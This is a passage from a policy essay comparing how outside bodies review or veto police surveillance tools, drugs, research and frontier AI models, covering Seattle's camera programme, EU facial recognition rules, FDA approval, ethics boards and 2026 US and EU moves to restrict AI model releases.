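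However, the group relied heavily on one member, Jennifer Lee of the ACLU of Washington. She told Southerland that many of the city's reports contained inaccuracies, contradictions and blatant omissions. Another member, Michelle Merriweather of the Urban League, said that without someone to interpret the reports, the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp". Because the city doesn't pay members, it gets its expertise from organisations that can spare staff. Lee's employer campaigns against many of these tools, so a council member who likes the tools has an easy excuse to discount her reading.

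An average of about nine people commented on each technology, which did not make up for the shortage of experts. The patrol readers drew more comments, 129 in all, from two focus groups, five meetings and an online survey, though some people commented more than once. The city's review found that the few people who took part asked mostly about how the tools worked and about security, and less about civil liberties or which neighbourhoods the tools would affect.

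The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* shows that the council eventually approved every group on its list. The same process covered hidden cameras, software for extracting data from phones, bomb-disposal robots, and a spotting scope that the electricity company uses to read meters from a distance. It also covered a phone that police throw to a hostage-taker so that they can negotiate. The city held public meetings on the phone in April 2023, and the council approved it a year later.

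### Cameras and a crime centre

The council moved faster on a much larger request. In February 2024 the city opened public comment on street cameras and a real-time crime centre, where analysts watch live video alongside police records and 911 calls. The mayor dropped a gunshot locator from the package in May. The council approved the rest on 8 October, eight months after comment opened.

The council authorised 62 cameras in three areas, although both the working group and the city's civil rights office had raised serious concerns. It attached the condition that it would evaluate the programme in 2026 and 2027, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025). Police switched the system on in spring 2025. That September, before either evaluation, the council voted to extend the cameras to three more areas.

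Axios' *Seattle expands real-time surveillance tools* (2025) reports that more than 100 people and organisations opposed the extension at the council meeting. The civil rights office asked for footage to be kept for no more than 7 to 14 days, but the ordinance still allowed 30. Council member Debora Juarez said she would rely on facts and "subject matter expertise". PubliCola pointed out that the city's own working group had strongly recommended against the programme.

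Katie Wilson, who had campaigned for mayor as a critic of surveillance, paused most of the extension in March 2026. She hired the Policing Project, the New York University centre that had staffed Axon's ethics board, to audit the crime centre's effect on civil liberties. The Policing Project spent eight months on the audit and made 19 recommendations.

The auditors found problems that a volunteer could hardly have discovered from an impact report. Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026), based on 220,000 responses to 911 calls, claimed that police were three times more likely to arrest an offender when the centre's analysts helped. But police counted any action by an analyst as help, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful, according to Barnett's *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*. Police used the same definition when they said the centre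 had assisted in 17 homicide cases in 2025 and helped close ten.

The rules were also looser than they looked. Official policy allowed the centre to help with "serious and violent" crimes, which police took to include "misdemeanors of all kinds". Police said they kept footage for only five days unless an investigation needed it, but they had never written that limit down and could have raised it to 30 days without changing any policy. They also told the auditors that when they tested the software that searches video for objects, a search for a person in grey trousers and a grey shirt returned a pigeon.

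Even this audit covered only part of the system. It didn't assess whether the cameras reduce crime, which the city had asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to study. Sundberg (2026), in *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*, reports that the audit also didn't examine cybersecurity or the plate readers, which police had switched off to comply with the new state law.

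The auditors' independence was also open to question. Seattle's police chief, Shon Barnes, sat on the Policing Project's advisory board until March 2026, and Axon, which supplies the city's cameras, funded some of the project's work until 2022. But the findings were critical enough of the police that neither link seems to have softened them much.

Wilson approved the expansion the day after the Policing Project published its audit on 9 November. She accepted several of the recommendations but left out the most ambitious, which would require a warrant before police use the footage to trace someone's past movements. She said police didn't use the system that way. *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle* (Barnett, 2026) reports that a police spokesman agreed and said this was largely because following a person from camera to camera was too cumbersome. That is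 a poor reason to leave out the rule, since better software could soon make the tracking easy.

Wilson conceded that no "controlled experiment" had shown how much the cameras helped, but she trusted what officers and analysts had told her. KIRO 7's *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras* (2026) reports that the city planned to spend several months working through the recommendations while going ahead with the cameras. Paying for expertise gave Seattle a much better account of its system. But the auditors could only recommend changes, and the council had already authorised the cameras, so the mayor was deciding whether to end her own pause.

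### What 92 per cent accuracy can hide

The West Midlands committee, which advises the police and has no veto, includes computer scientists among its volunteers. Even these specialists can miss an important number if the police present it alongside more favourable ones. The lab's evaluation of its offender model, which Oswald and colleagues reproduce in their 2024 study, is an example. The model flags an offender when it estimates a probability above 0.6 that they will commit a high-harm crime within two years.

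The lab reported four measures for September 2021 to April 2022:

- Accuracy, 0.92: the share of all the model's classifications that were right.
- Sensitivity, 0.75: among people who did move on to high-harm crime, the share the model flagged.
- Specificity, 0.93: among people who did not, the share the model left unflagged.
- Precision, 0.38: among the people the model flagged, the share who did move on to high-harm crime.

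The first three sound good, and a busy reader might stop there. To see what they mean for people, we need to know how common high-harm crime was in the group. The lab's figures let us work it out. Call the unknown share *p*. The model correctly flags 0.75*p* of the group. It also wrongly flags 7 per cent of everyone else, which is 0.07(1 − *p*). Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

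0.38 = 0.75*p* ÷ (0.75*p* + 0.07(1 − *p*))

Solving this gives *p* ≈ 0.054, or about 54 people in every 1,000. The published measures are rounded, so the counts below are approximate.

| Per 1,000 people | Moved on to high-harm crime | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 | 893 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

The model was right about 921 people, hence the 92 per cent, but 880 of those were people it correctly did not flag. Most of the people it did flag, 66 of 107, were false alarms. A useless model that never flagged anyone would have been right about 946 people, or nearly 95 per cent.

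The model has some predictive value, since a flagged person was about seven times as likely as the average person in the group to move on to high-harm crime. If a flag led to an offer of drug treatment, 66 unnecessary offers might be acceptable to reach 41 people, but the same error rate would be much harder to defend if a flag led to police visiting the person's home. The lab's evaluation found that offender managers did not use the forecasts much, though the forecasts might matter in borderline cases.

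Precision had fallen since the lab first tested the model, while the other three measures had barely changed. This can happen to an unchanged model if high-harm crime becomes rarer in the group. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 had moved on to such crime instead of 54. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would have flagged 75 people correctly and 63 wrongly, so most flags would have been right. Accuracy would have been 91 per cent, compared with the 92 per cent the lab reported. A committee that watched only accuracy would have thought the model was holding steady or improving while its flags became much less reliable.

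The lab was unsure why precision had fallen. Few people had moved on to high-harm crime during the period, which made performance hard to assess. The number classed as high harm had also jumped in January 2022 for no clear reason. A rebuild later that year improved precision in early tests, but in 2024 the lab was still trying to fix low precision.

In April 2019 the committee had praised the lab for trying to avoid wrongly flagging people. But the minutes for November 2022, when it received the evaluation, and those of later meetings record no comment on the fall in precision. Someone may have raised it without the minute-taker writing it down. The committee had objected to a weak forecast before, when it saw the 54 per cent figure for Most Serious Violence. If that figure was also precision, the committee let a worse one pass here without recorded comment.

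Some of the model's inputs were even harder to judge. The lab had used a statistical method to sort the words in police records into "topics", and then fed the topics into the model. When the committee asked about this in 2019, the lab sent a list of features, including "topic1_max_value". Its briefing paper defined this feature as the "Maximum probability of pertinent IMS logs being topic 1". Members could not tell from that definition whether topic 1 was about knives or missed appointments. The lab appears to have dropped these features when it rebuilt the model.

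The papers would be more useful with the table above on the first page, along with a sentence on what officers do when the model flags someone. The lab already does something similar with its planner for forecasting reported crime, which shows its error rate to the officers using it. Longer papers would not necessarily have helped, since one committee member warned that nobody would have time to read the briefing pack before the meeting if it got too big.

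### Reviewers who can't see the data

A reviewer who understands every measure still has to trust whoever calculated it. Members of Oakland's advisory commission mostly had to rely on the police department's own account. Brian Hofer, then its chair, complained in 2021 that volunteers "cannot confirm the veracity of what the police are claiming" because they had no access to the raw, confidential data. To check a police report that all plate searches were for proper investigations, for example, a commissioner would need the search log, with the reason and case number for each search.

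The commissioners could do useful work when they got material. They found that most plate searches came within 48 hours, based on emails that police had supplied to justify keeping the records for two years. But police had chosen those emails, so the commissioners couldn't know what the full search log would have shown.

Police have good reasons not to give volunteers raw logs, which can contain victims' names and details of live investigations. A city could give vetted staff access to the logs and let them report totals and breaches to the board. This would protect victims without leaving police to check their own claims.

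Berkeley went further by giving its Police Accountability Board, which advises the city on surveillance tools, the power to obtain records, require police employees to appear, and issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence). The board took over from an older commission in July 2021. Southerland, writing in early 2022, thought it was too early to tell what difference the new powers would make, and gave no example of the board using them on a surveillance tool. So there is little evidence yet that subpoenas improve this kind of review.

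Subpoenas also can't produce records that don't exist. The Seattle audit urged the city to fix its system's failure to log AI searches of video, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). Oakland's plate readers similarly could not support audits. A board should therefore ask for a working search log before it recommends a tool, and the council should refuse to approve any tool without one.

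### Which cures have worked

Paid staff with access to the system have the best record. Seattle's volunteers made good arguments about how long to keep licence plate records, but it took full-time auditors to find out what police meant by "support". The Policing Project had done the same kind of work in Baltimore, where police filmed the city from an aeroplane and were supposed to keep the footage for only 45 days. It found that police were keeping the footage more or less indefinitely. A federal appeals court later ruled that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment.

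Permanent staff can also keep reviewing a system after the vote to approve it. In September 2026 Seattle's inspector general found that police and city leaders "did not sufficiently consider" private cameras when they developed and approved the crime centre, as Through the Static's *OIG analysis of Seattle’s surveillance systems finds gaps in guardrails* (2026) reports. The council had authorised 62 police cameras in 2024. By November 2026 the centre could view more than 500, including traffic cameras and private businesses' cameras, and request footage from about 900 more. The inspector general's criticism was useful, but it came almost two years after the council's first vote.

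Auditors can establish whether police follow their rules, but they can't necessarily tell whether a tool works. Barry Friedman, the Policing Project's founder, said that answering that question takes social scientists and is very hard even for them, because they have to find a fair comparison group. Independent testing can answer it, as the trials of plate readers and studies of gunshot detectors did, but it takes time. Seattle's council approved the city's expansion in 2025 and the mayor approved it in 2026, both without waiting for a controlled test. If a council wants test results to affect its decision, it has to make expansion depend on them. Seattle's council only promised to look at the programme in 2026 and 2027.

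Deadlines have a weaker record. Southerland found that in early 2022, almost three years after San Francisco passed its ordinance, the city's police listed 44 surveillance technologies and only two had approved policies. At Seattle's early pace of two police tools a year, 44 would take 22 years. The ACLU's model bill gives police a reason to hurry by making them stop using a tool after 180 days without approval. But a board of volunteers would have to read dozens of reports in those six months, and could easily approve tools it had barely examined. San Diego extended its own deadline when it faced a similar workload.

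Sending only high-risk tools to the council, as San Jose does, would save the most time. A spotting scope for reading electricity meters did not need a council vote. Seattle already has part of this system. Its chief technology officer screens technology purchases and must send the council a list of the decisions within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The City of Seattle's *Q2 2026 Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) shows that the city still produces these lists, which let outsiders challenge a purchase that the city has wrongly classed as harmless.

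But a tool can become riskier after the city has sorted it by risk. According to Sundberg (2026), in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities*, two reports released by October 2026 found that some of Seattle's traffic cameras were streaming through the police crime centre without authorisation. On their own, the cameras look like a good candidate for light review, because they are meant to spot congestion, anyone can watch them live online, and the city doesn't archive the video. A city that sorts tools by risk should therefore reassess a tool whenever someone connects it to a new system, and it will need paid staff to notice when that happens.

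## Bodies that do hold a veto: judges, drug regulators and research ethics boards

Seattle's council can ignore its working group, and the West Midlands chief constable can ignore the ethics panel. Some other outside bodies hold a veto. Under European law, a judge can stop police from using facial recognition to search a street for someone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, and a university's ethics board can stop a professor from running an experiment.

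### Permission for each use of live facial recognition

*Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Finding a shoplifter doesn't qualify, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

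The exceptions apply only if a country passes a law stating which of them it will use, for which crimes, and who will decide on requests. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out that a country can also keep the ban complete.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, police must then assess how the system could affect people's rights and register it in an EU database. For each use, they send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority "whose decision is binding". The court or authority decides whether the use is necessary and proportionate, and police must keep to limits on time, place and the people they are looking for. If the software finds a match, two trained people must confirm it separately before police act on it. Police must also notify the data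 protection authority and the market regulator of each use.

A US council approves a tool once, and police may then use it thousands of times. The EU rule makes police justify each use, so the authority is better placed to stop a bad one. But the authority reviews one request at a time and may never have to consider whether police should own the system at all. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the Act also lists factors to weigh without specifying who should weigh them, how or when.

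In an emergency, police may start without permission if they could not realistically have got it first, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and any results. Oakland's commission, by contrast, can only comment afterwards, and the Home Office has announced no power for its planned British watchdog to refuse permission in advance.

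The 24-hour limit applies to the request, though, and the authority then needs time to answer. Italy gives it another 24 hours, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). Police could therefore scan a square for almost two days before the authority refused. By then a protest would probably be over, and deleting the data would not undo any arrests already made.

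### Italy's law and the dispute over who signs

In March 2026 Italian police still could not lawfully use live facial recognition because the country had no law authorising it, as the digital rights group Hermes Center (2026) pointed out. The government then drafted one. In July the EU warned that the draft conflicted with the AI Act, as Magenta reported in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Ministers approved an amended version on 4 August, and it took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

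Police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose, and must delete it when the authorisation expires. The law also forbids them to build the database by collecting images in bulk from the web, as Clearview AI did.

Italian reports differ on who gives permission. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition and beyond* names the public prosecutor, while il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes checks by both a prosecutor and a judge. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said the two would divide the work but did not explain how. Critics want a judge to give permission because the prosecutor represents one side in a criminal case.

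Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and don't take orders from ministers, which helps the government's case. But in 2021, in a case from Estonia, the EU's highest court held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to phone location data. The court could well apply the same reasoning to facial recognition.

In *AI Act all'italiana*, Padella (2026) criticised a draft that allowed authorisations of 15 days, renewable for another 15, saying this amounted to continuous surveillance. A month of scanning at a railway station would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement of a strict time limit.

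It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have passed the necessary law. Many missed the deadline even for naming a regulator, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. The German state of Hesse passed its own law in December 2024, and its police began using live recognition around Frankfurt's main station the following July. Each search requires a judge's order. Hungary changed its law in March 2025 to let police use facial recognition at Pride events. EDRi's *Legal analysis* argues that the Hungarian laws violate the AI Act's ban.

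*Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported on Italy's law the day after it took effect, but the law had only given police the right to request authorisation. No Italian authorisation or refusal seems to have become public by early December 2026, and there appears to be no published count of such decisions for Hesse either.

The record on wiretaps suggests that refusals will be rare. American judges authorise a couple of thousand or more wiretaps in a typical year and refuse a handful at most. As with city councils, the low number of refusals may mean that judges approve requests with little scrutiny or that police and prosecutors submit only strong ones.

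### How the FDA approves a drug

From 1938 American companies had to show the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it, but they could start selling it if the agency didn't object by a deadline. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the deadline each time. By the end of 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and it harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

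Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but some Americans took it anyway. The company had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use, which did not need approval.

Congress tightened both rules in 1962. A company must now file its plans before it tests a drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, and it must show that the drug is safe and that it works. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market. In Oakland, by contrast, a proposal can go on to the council if the commission does not respond.

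Trials usually take place in three phases. The first gives the drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. The second tests whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. The third may involve 300 to 3,000 and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. By the FDA's rough figures, 70 per cent of drugs move on from the first phase, a third from the second and 25 to 30 per cent from the third. Multiplying these rates suggests that about 6 drugs in 100 get through all three phases. Companies abandon most of the others themselves, and only a small share are formally refused.

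From 1938 to 1962, the FDA let drugs onto the market on safety grounds alone. When it later reviewed about 3,400 of those products, it judged more than 1,000 ineffective. Police technology is in roughly the same position today. For years, cities bought gunshot detectors without anyone having to prove that they reduced shootings.

Company fees cover roughly two thirds of the budget for the FDA's human drug programme. Companies have paid these fees since 1992, and in return the agency aims to decide by set dates, usually within ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. In the 2025 financial year the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, owed even if the FDA turned the drug down. The deadlines may do more harm than the fees. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before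 a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

The agency also has advisory committees of outside experts, which it can overrule. In November 2020, ten of one committee's eleven members rejected the main evidence for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA, which holds the veto, approved the drug anyway the following June. Three committee members resigned, much as Axon's board members did a year later, and the manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024.

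Withdrawing a drug takes longer than refusing to approve one. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company run another trial. That trial failed in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and Makena stayed on sale until April 2023. San Diego's yearly vote ended the city's use of license plate readers faster, partly because the police had no comparable right to keep them during an appeal.

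### The easier route for similar devices

The FDA requires less evidence for most medical devices than for drugs. The riskiest new devices need clinical data, but a manufacturer can usually sell a moderate-risk device after showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This avoids a lot of unnecessary testing when a company makes a minor change, such as a new handle on a surgical tool.

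Small differences between devices add up. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one artificial hip back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each comparison in the chain may have looked reasonable, but the last device was very different from the first. The FDA had cleared the hip without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many of the about 93,000 patients worldwide who had received one needed a second operation.

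Most AI-enabled medical devices have reached the American market by this route. A city that used it for surveillance would let police replace one plate reader with another without a full review. That is reasonable unless the new model can also search for faces. The city could require a fresh review whenever a tool gains a function or a data source, however similar the hardware is.

### Research ethics boards

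The institutional review board, which approves research on people, is the closest match to a volunteer police board with a veto. Congress moved to require such boards in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

Federal rules require a research ethics board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can suspend a study that goes wrong. University officials may block research the board has approved, but they may not approve research it has refused.

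Ethics review can be slow and laborious, even for low-risk research. For *Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research* (2006), Green, Lowery and colleagues sent the same low-risk study of general practice to boards at 43 hospitals and clinics run by the US veterans' health service. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took from 52 to 798 days, and staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process.

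The project was the same everywhere, so at least some boards must have misjudged it. Differences in local patients and law can justify some variation, but hardly a range from exemption to refusal. Since 2020 the United States has required most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single board. This saves time and prevents contradictory decisions, but any mistake the board makes affects every site.

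Boards can also be too lenient. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office made up a surgical gel and a study to test it, then sent the plan to three commercial boards, which charge researchers for their reviews. Two rejected it, with one member calling it the worst thing they had ever seen, but the third approved it unanimously.

It is hard to say whether research ethics boards protect people overall. Abbott and Grady (2011) reviewed 43 empirical studies of the boards, which had by then held binding vetoes for almost forty years, and found plenty of evidence on delays and inconsistency but very little on whether review makes participants safer.

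### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone with a veto can approve something harmful or refuse something useful. A stricter standard reduces harmful approvals but increases refusals of useful proposals. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, and people go without the benefits of a good proposal while they wait.

Drug regulators have good reason to fear approving a dangerous drug more than delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can find each other and sue, but people who die waiting for a good one seldom know that it would have saved them. An elected council may feel the opposite pressure. A member who votes against plate-reading cameras can expect blame for the next unsolved murder, while a driver stopped over a misread plate rarely makes the news.

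The second error can be large. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had led to the loss of at most 56,000. The estimate depends on how much patients gained from the new drugs, which is hard to measure, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

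The right standard also depends on what people stand to lose, so a single standard for every proposal would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept. The usual limit is 2.5 per cent. They estimated that the best limit was about 25 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1 and 2 per cent for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

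### When a veto is worth having

We can put the two errors into one calculation. Let *q* be the chance that a proposal is harmful, *d* the chance that the board catches a harmful proposal, and *H* the harm such a proposal would do. Let *f* be the chance that the board refuses a good proposal, *B* the benefit lost when it does, and *C* the cost of review, including losses from delay.

With no review, every proposal goes ahead, and the average result is (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*. With a veto, a share *f* of the good proposals fail and only a share 1 − *d* of the harmful ones get through, so the average result is (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *q*(1 − *d*)*H* − *C*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that the veto pays when:

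*q·d·H* > (1 − *q*)·*f·B* + *C*

Suppose a city considers 100 surveillance tools, 10 of them harmful. Each harmful tool would do $4 million of damage, and each good one would bring $1 million of benefit. A review board blocks half of the harmful tools and a tenth of the good ones, and each review costs $50,000. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the dollar cost of a wrongful arrest.

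The board blocks five harmful tools, which saves $20 million. It also blocks nine good ones, which loses $9 million, and the reviews cost $5 million. The city gains $6 million, or $60,000 per proposal, even though the board blocks more good tools than harmful ones.

| What changes | Harm avoided | Benefit lost plus review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | $14 million | Gain of $6 million |
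| The board catches 3 harmful tools in 10, not 5 | $12 million | $14 million | Loss of $2 million |
| The board wrongly refuses a fifth of good tools | $20 million | $23 million | Loss of $3 million |
| Only 1 tool in 100 is harmful | $2 million | $14.9 million | Loss of $12.9 million |

The last row supports sorting tools by risk, as San Jose does. The second row shows the risk of giving a veto to volunteers who can't see the search logs, since they may catch too few problems to justify their mistaken refusals.

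The formula compares a veto with no review, but Oakland and San Diego already have advisory boards and pay for the reviews. A veto would change the outcome only where the council would otherwise overrule its board. With the same figures, blocking those tools does more good than harm if more than one in five of them is harmful, because a harmful tool does four times as much harm as a good one does good. In the example, 5 of the 14 tools the board objects to are harmful, well above one in five, so a veto would help if the council overruled its board at random. It could make things worse if the council mostly overruled the board when the board was wrong.

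The formula also leaves out how people respond to a veto. Police might stop proposing the worst tools, which would lower *q*, or answer questions more fully, which would raise *d*. They might also bypass the board, which can't catch a harmful tool it never reviews.

A city could measure *d* the way the government's investigators did, by occasionally slipping the board a test proposal with a known flaw. Measuring *f* is harder, because nobody finds out how a refused tool would have worked. The city would have to run small, closely watched trials of a few refused tools, and it should choose ones that could do little damage if the board was right.

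## Who can block a frontier AI model today, and who should

No US agency has approval power over frontier models like the FDA's power over drugs. But the federal government made one company withdraw two models in June 2026 and got another to limit a release, using export law and an arrangement it calls voluntary. The European Union has a written power to restrict or recall a model but doesn't seem to have used it.

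### The voluntary framework in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

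The order sets up two things that a licensing agency would need. The National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, administers classified tests of what a model can do, and the government manages a pre-release review period, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. A draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

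Companies don't have to take part. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further, because a permit system needs a new act of Congress or authority under an existing law, and the order cites neither. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the tests more weight, because a mandatory system would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

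The secrecy bothered people on both sides. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* thought the order was a step toward licensing and called it "egregious" to classify how the voluntary system would work. Most AI company employees have no security clearance, so many of the people building a model could not learn how the government would judge it.

### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

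Ten days after the order, the government stopped two models without using the new framework. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everyone late on Friday evening. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's citizenship.

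Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which it can send confidentially to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis weak. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to nearly every non-citizen who isn't a lawful resident. It did not explain what military use it had in mind.

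Commerce also had to treat using a chatbot as an export. American law counts some transfers inside the country as exports, such as when an engineer shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague. But a Fable user receives only answers to questions, never the code or the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and needs in order to run. Under its own earlier rules, Commerce treated cloud computing as a service outside export control and did not count potential access to a technology as receiving it.

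Commerce's best reply is to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access to the model gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as releasing the code.

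A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had no authority to impose the export controls. A week later Commerce lifted them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

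A company in Anthropic's position has few ways to appeal. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but such a case takes months, and by then rivals may have taken its customers.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the episode "the worst version" of a licensing system. The government acted on an apparent report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, without an agreed test or threshold. It was already in dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing a company it disliked. This criticism of the procedure seems right to me, but it leaves open whether the models were dangerous, because nobody outside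 the government and the company had the evidence to judge.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, the government influenced a second release without a formal order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI could legally have refused, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight.

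In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) also describes a de facto licensing system, and asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether a company that joins can still share its models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

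The pressure on the largest American companies can fairly be called "licensing", because they now have good reason to wait for the government's agreement before a major release. But the arrangement is weaker than a licence in other ways. A company that applies for a licence normally knows the standard, gets a decision by some date and can appeal against a refusal, whereas here the government can deny that it refused anything. The police boards in Oakland and San Diego have no veto, but residents can at least read their recommendations and see how each council member voted.

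The administration has asked companies to do more of the checking themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards but gives nobody outside a company a veto. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

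### The EU's power to recall a model

The European Commission has the clearest legal authority to stop a frontier model. Its AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The office can demand documents and test the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

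These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The office may first hold talks with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts. By early December there appeared to be no public case of the Commission restricting or recalling a model.

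This power lets the Commission intervene, but companies don't need its permission to release a model. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission would struggle to reach a model that an American company was still training or using only internally.

### California, New York and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a release. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and also requires no approval before release. New York's legislature first passed a version that would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk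 of critical harm, but the governor negotiated its removal. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar ban.

Both states therefore considered a rule against unsafe releases and chose disclosure requirements instead. They also differ from the EU on which models to cover. California's law starts at 10²⁶ training calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, warns that such disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often been serious obstacles to passing laws.

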